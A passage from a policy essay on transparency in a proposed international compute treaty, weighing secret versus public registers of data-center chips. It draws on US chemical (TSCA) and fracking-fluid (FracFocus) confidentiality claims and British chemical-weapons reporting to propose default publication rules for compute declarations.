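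Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. One plan would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility for confidential computations. Scher and Thiergart likewise found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research and development.

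Sealing the register itself should be easier, because it requires no new chips and hash functions are already widely used. The team behind the warhead system demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Governments adapting it for compute would have to turn the treaty's rules, including exceptions for emergency transfers, into precise tests that a computer could run. The prototype handles only two countries, and Perry leaves agreements with more members to future work.

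Small operators would also need help. A university with three eight-chip servers is unlikely to run its own proof software, so the national authority would probably seal its entry for it. The secretariat would see less, but the authority would still hold the university's figures in readable form, and someone could obtain them by breaking into its systems or filing a freedom-of-information request.

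## Who checks a company's claim that data must stay secret?

Managed access and sealed entries protect whatever the rules let an operator keep confidential, but someone has to decide what that includes. If operator A made that decision itself, it would probably mark its whole declaration as secret, because marking a field is easy and a leak could be expensive. American experience with new chemicals and drilling fluids suggests that companies often claim secrecy when officials rarely check.

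### The case for openness

A compute treaty would restrict a powerful industry to prevent a danger that most people can't assess for themselves. If the register and the inspection results were both secret, citizens would have to take their government's word that the treaty was working. Legislators would vote on the national authority's budget without knowing whether operators had filed on time. Researchers who use satellite images to find data centers couldn't tell which centers were missing from the register.

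Governments may also have a reason to overlook violations. Officials might not search hard for an undeclared cluster if it helps their country's leading AI company compete with foreign rivals. An independent researcher is less likely to have that conflict of interest.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that states and inspectors verify compliance, not the public. Inspectors can open A's servers and count the chips, but a newspaper reader can't tell whether A's declaration is true. Foreign governments have satellites, spies and a strong interest in catching violations. Under a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would also see the declarations.

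This is a good argument about who should count the chips, but it is weaker if the treaty follows the IAEA's practice of keeping declarations from other governments, because fewer people could then notice a gap. Inspectors also check whether a declaration is true, not whether it needs to stay secret. Unless the law makes someone responsible for checking the need for secrecy, probably nobody will.

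A register can be open without publishing every entry. For example, the low filing rate for European data centers is public even though each site's figures are secret.

### Chemical notifications

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires American companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they make a new chemical. In 2009 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that about 95% of these notices contained some information the company claimed was confidential. Evaluating the claims took a lot of time and resources, and the EPA didn't challenge most of them.

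A high rate doesn't prove abuse, because a notice can contain hundreds of pages and a single secret is enough for it to count toward the rate. But GAO reported in 1994 that the EPA thought many claims weren't necessary to protect trade secrets and lacked the resources to challenge them. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) found that the extent to which claims were warranted was still unknown.

This lack of scrutiny may have encouraged companies to make more claims. *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favors disclosure, describes a report on the program's early years. That report found that companies claimed confidentiality more often as they learned that unjustified claims had little or no consequence.

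### The drilling-fluid register

FracFocus is a public register of the chemicals that American oil and gas companies pump into wells to fracture rock. It began in 2011 as a voluntary scheme, and 23 states now require companies to use it. In most states a company can write "trade secret" or "proprietary" in place of a chemical's name, with little or no oversight.

An early EPA analysis of more than 39,000 forms found at least one secret chemical in 70% of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024) found in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* that the share of forms with a secrecy claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. They point out that health researchers can't study the effects of chemicals whose names are secret.

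*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) examined 108,137 forms and found that companies had withheld about 18% of the individual ingredients and disclosed the rest.

The organizers of FracFocus thought a better form would reduce secrecy. The old form listed each chemical under the branded product that contained it, so a competitor might work out the product's recipe. A newer form lists products and chemicals separately. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, studied 96,449 forms and found that withholding rates were four times lower when companies listed them separately.

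The improvement didn't last. FracFocus made the new form its default in 2016, and from July to September of that year companies withheld something on 76% of the new forms, compared with 93% of the old ones. By the last quarter of 2018, Trickey and colleagues found, the rates were 88% for the new forms and 85% for the old. The few companies that chose the new form before 2016 may have been more willing to disclose. Operators of compute clusters might also keep claiming secrecy after a government has given them safer ways to report.

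In California, companies withheld nothing on any of the 370 forms that Trickey and colleagues examined. The state requires companies to give a government department a full list of chemicals, even if they claim a trade secret, and lists the chemicals separately from the products. Virginia's forms all used separate lists too, but 49% of them still withheld something. California's legal duty to disclose seems to have mattered more than the format, although 370 forms is a small sample.

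Some of the secrets are probably valuable. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, studied 47,500 wells in seven states that require companies to justify secrecy claims. They counted an ingredient as secret only if the company hid both its name and its identification number. They found that 56% of the wells had at least one secret ingredient, and that these wells were more productive on average.

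The share of wells with a secret ingredient rose from 45% before the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 to 77% afterwards. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite attribute much of the increase to the act in states where trade-secret law had been weak. They found no sign that companies had used the new protection to hide more toxic chemicals. Companies may therefore claim more secrecy both because nobody checks and because the law makes secrets safer to use.

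Outsiders had few ways to challenge a company's claim that a fracking chemical was a trade secret. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* describes a landowner who looks up a nearby well and finds that the company has withheld the name of a chemical disclosed on other forms. FracFocus, the registry that holds the forms, can refuse to tell her more because public-records laws don't apply to it. Unless the company also filed with the state, she can't ask the state to review the claim. A government that let an industry body run its compute register could create the same problem.

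### Four remedies

In 1994 the EPA proposed that companies justify many confidentiality claims when they filed them and that claims lapse unless renewed. Industry strongly opposed the plan and the agency never completed it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. Congress adopted both ideas in its 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act and added regular reviews.

**Reasons at filing.** A company now has to explain most secrecy claims when it submits the information. Under a similar compute rule, company A would state who knows its chip count, how it keeps the number private and what a rival could do with it. An official could compare the answers with A's press releases. Having to give reasons might also stop A from claiming secrecy for an address already on public maps.

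The EPA has 90 days to review every claim that the identity of a chemical already on the market must stay secret. It must also review a representative sample of at least 25% of other claims, except for types the law exempts. The EPA says a company can appeal a denial to a US District Court.

Most confidentiality claims made to the EPA expire after ten years. Under the procedure in EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency gives at least 60 days' notice, and the company must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires. The EPA can extend the claim by up to ten years. If the company misses the deadline, the EPA may publish the information without further notice.

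Denying unjustified secrecy claims is a weak deterrent on its own, because a company that loses a claim is no worse off than if it had never made one, apart from the paperwork. Suppose that hiding a fact that doesn't deserve protection is worth $20,000 to company A, and that officials review 25% of claims and reject every unjustified one they review. A would keep the benefit three times out of four, so the claim would be worth $15,000 on average. A fine would have to exceed $60,000 to make the claim unprofitable, since 25% of $60,000 is $15,000.

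Companies must certify their requests to the EPA, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. But a company can exaggerate the harm from disclosure without telling a provable lie. A more practical penalty might be to review every claim from an operator that has already had several rejected, and to charge the operator for the reviews.

### What the EPA's reviews found

The EPA had decided 10,693 cases by 1 April 2025, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61%), denied every claim in 3,042 (28%) and reached a mixed result in 1,168 (11%). Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases.

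The EPA rejected at least one claim in about 39% of decided cases, even though companies knew that it might check. This is the best available evidence that companies claim too much. It doesn't show that 39% of all claims are excessive, because the agency reviews some types of claim more often than others. Some companies may also have lost because they explained a genuine secret badly.

The reviews have been a heavy burden for the EPA. The agency presented its first decisions three and a half years after the reform, according to Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund. It did not finish detailed rules for making and reviewing claims until 2023. The statistics list 17,364 cases as still under review, despite the 90-day limit. That number is inconsistent with the other totals on the same page, so the true backlog may be smaller. There is no known published estimate of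 the program's total cost.

Expiring claims have added to the EPA's work. The first list of them, in April 2026, had 293 entries, according to National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026). The EPA expects several thousand submissions to reach their expiry dates by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. The law requires the EPA to decide on every extension request, so it can't review only a sample.

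If the EPA is late in reviewing a secrecy claim, the information stays secret. This protects companies from the agency's mistakes, but unjustified claims last longer when the agency is understaffed. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA was falling further behind its legal deadlines and would lose its power to collect fees on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted.

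EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) also lets companies renew a claim using the reasons they filed ten years earlier, unless the claim covers a chemical's identity. A compute rule could require new reasons, since a rival's use for a company's chip count would have changed in that time.

### What a closed register can still publish

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires the government to report to Parliament every year on how the act is working. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) is only 12 pages long and reveals almost nothing about individual companies.

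| Subject | What the report gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The number of organizations in each category every year since 1997 | Company names, chemicals and quantities |
| Deadlines | The dates on which Britain filed with the OPCW | The contents of the filings |
| Inspections | The number in each category and whether any issues remained | Names and addresses of private sites |
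| Licenses | 11 licenses for the most tightly controlled chemicals, two of which allowed production | The license holders |
| Imports | One transfer of these chemicals into Britain | The sender, recipient, chemical and amount |

In 2025 one organization declared chemicals from the most tightly controlled list, nine declared chemicals from the second list, and no organization declared any from the third. Another 66 declarations covered organic chemicals that are on none of the lists, and 253 covered quantities too small for a full declaration. The OPCW carried out five inspections, three at industrial sites and two at the government's laboratory at Porton Down, which the report does name.

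Declarations of unlisted organic chemicals have fallen by half since 1997, from 132 to 66, and a member of Parliament could ask whether the industry has shrunk or companies have stopped reporting. The department doesn't say how many companies should have declared and didn't, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether the register is complete.

A compute report could fill that gap. In the three-operator country, it could state that three operators had filed 12 quarterly declarations, how many were late, how many inspections took place and whether inspectors found any undeclared clusters. It could also count the secrecy claims that officials had received, reviewed and rejected. None of this would reveal A's chip count. A national chip total might reveal it, unless the authority withheld the total when there were too few operators.

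### A publication scheme for compute

The illustrative scheme below sets a default for each field, so officials would have to judge individual claims only when someone asked for an exception.

| Field | Default | Who might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name and filing record | Public | The operator |
| Address of a well-known site | Public | The operator or security officials |
| Address of a little-known site | Closed while the site operates | Residents or researchers |
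| Power capacity | Public if permits show it, otherwise after two years | The operator or residents |
| Chip types and counts | Public after two years | The operator or researchers |
| Interconnects | Closed for five years | The operator or researchers |
| Serial numbers | Closed while the chips are in use | Researchers |
| Tenants | Closed until the tenant announces the deal or the contract ends | The operator, tenant or journalists |
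| Expansion plans | Public two years after the chips arrive | The operator or investors |
| Inspection dates and results | Public without technical details | The operator or legislators |

An operator that wanted more secrecy would have to apply before the release date and give reasons. Anyone who wanted earlier access could ask a reviewer outside the national authority, since the authority might prefer to hide its own mistakes. Either side could appeal to a court, and the field would stay secret until the court ruled.

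Operators should have a chance to comment before outsiders receive their data. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the EPA to give campaign groups 84 complete chemical notices under a confidentiality order. Mondaq's *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, written from industry's point of view, complains that the groups and the agency negotiated the terms without the companies that had filed the notices. A compute law could give a few vetted researchers similar access, as long as operators were notified first. The researchers could compare the register with satellite images but not publish its entries.

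Fixed defaults would also save work, because most operators would have no reason to make a claim. Without them, if 1,000 clusters each made one secrecy claim per quarterly filing, checking a 25% sample would require 1,000 reviews a year. The EPA has averaged about 1,200 decisions a year and can't keep up.

The defaults could still be too generous, as the EU's blanket secrecy clause for data centers probably is. A legislature could reduce this risk by reviewing the list every few years, using evidence on whether releasing older chip counts had hurt anyone.
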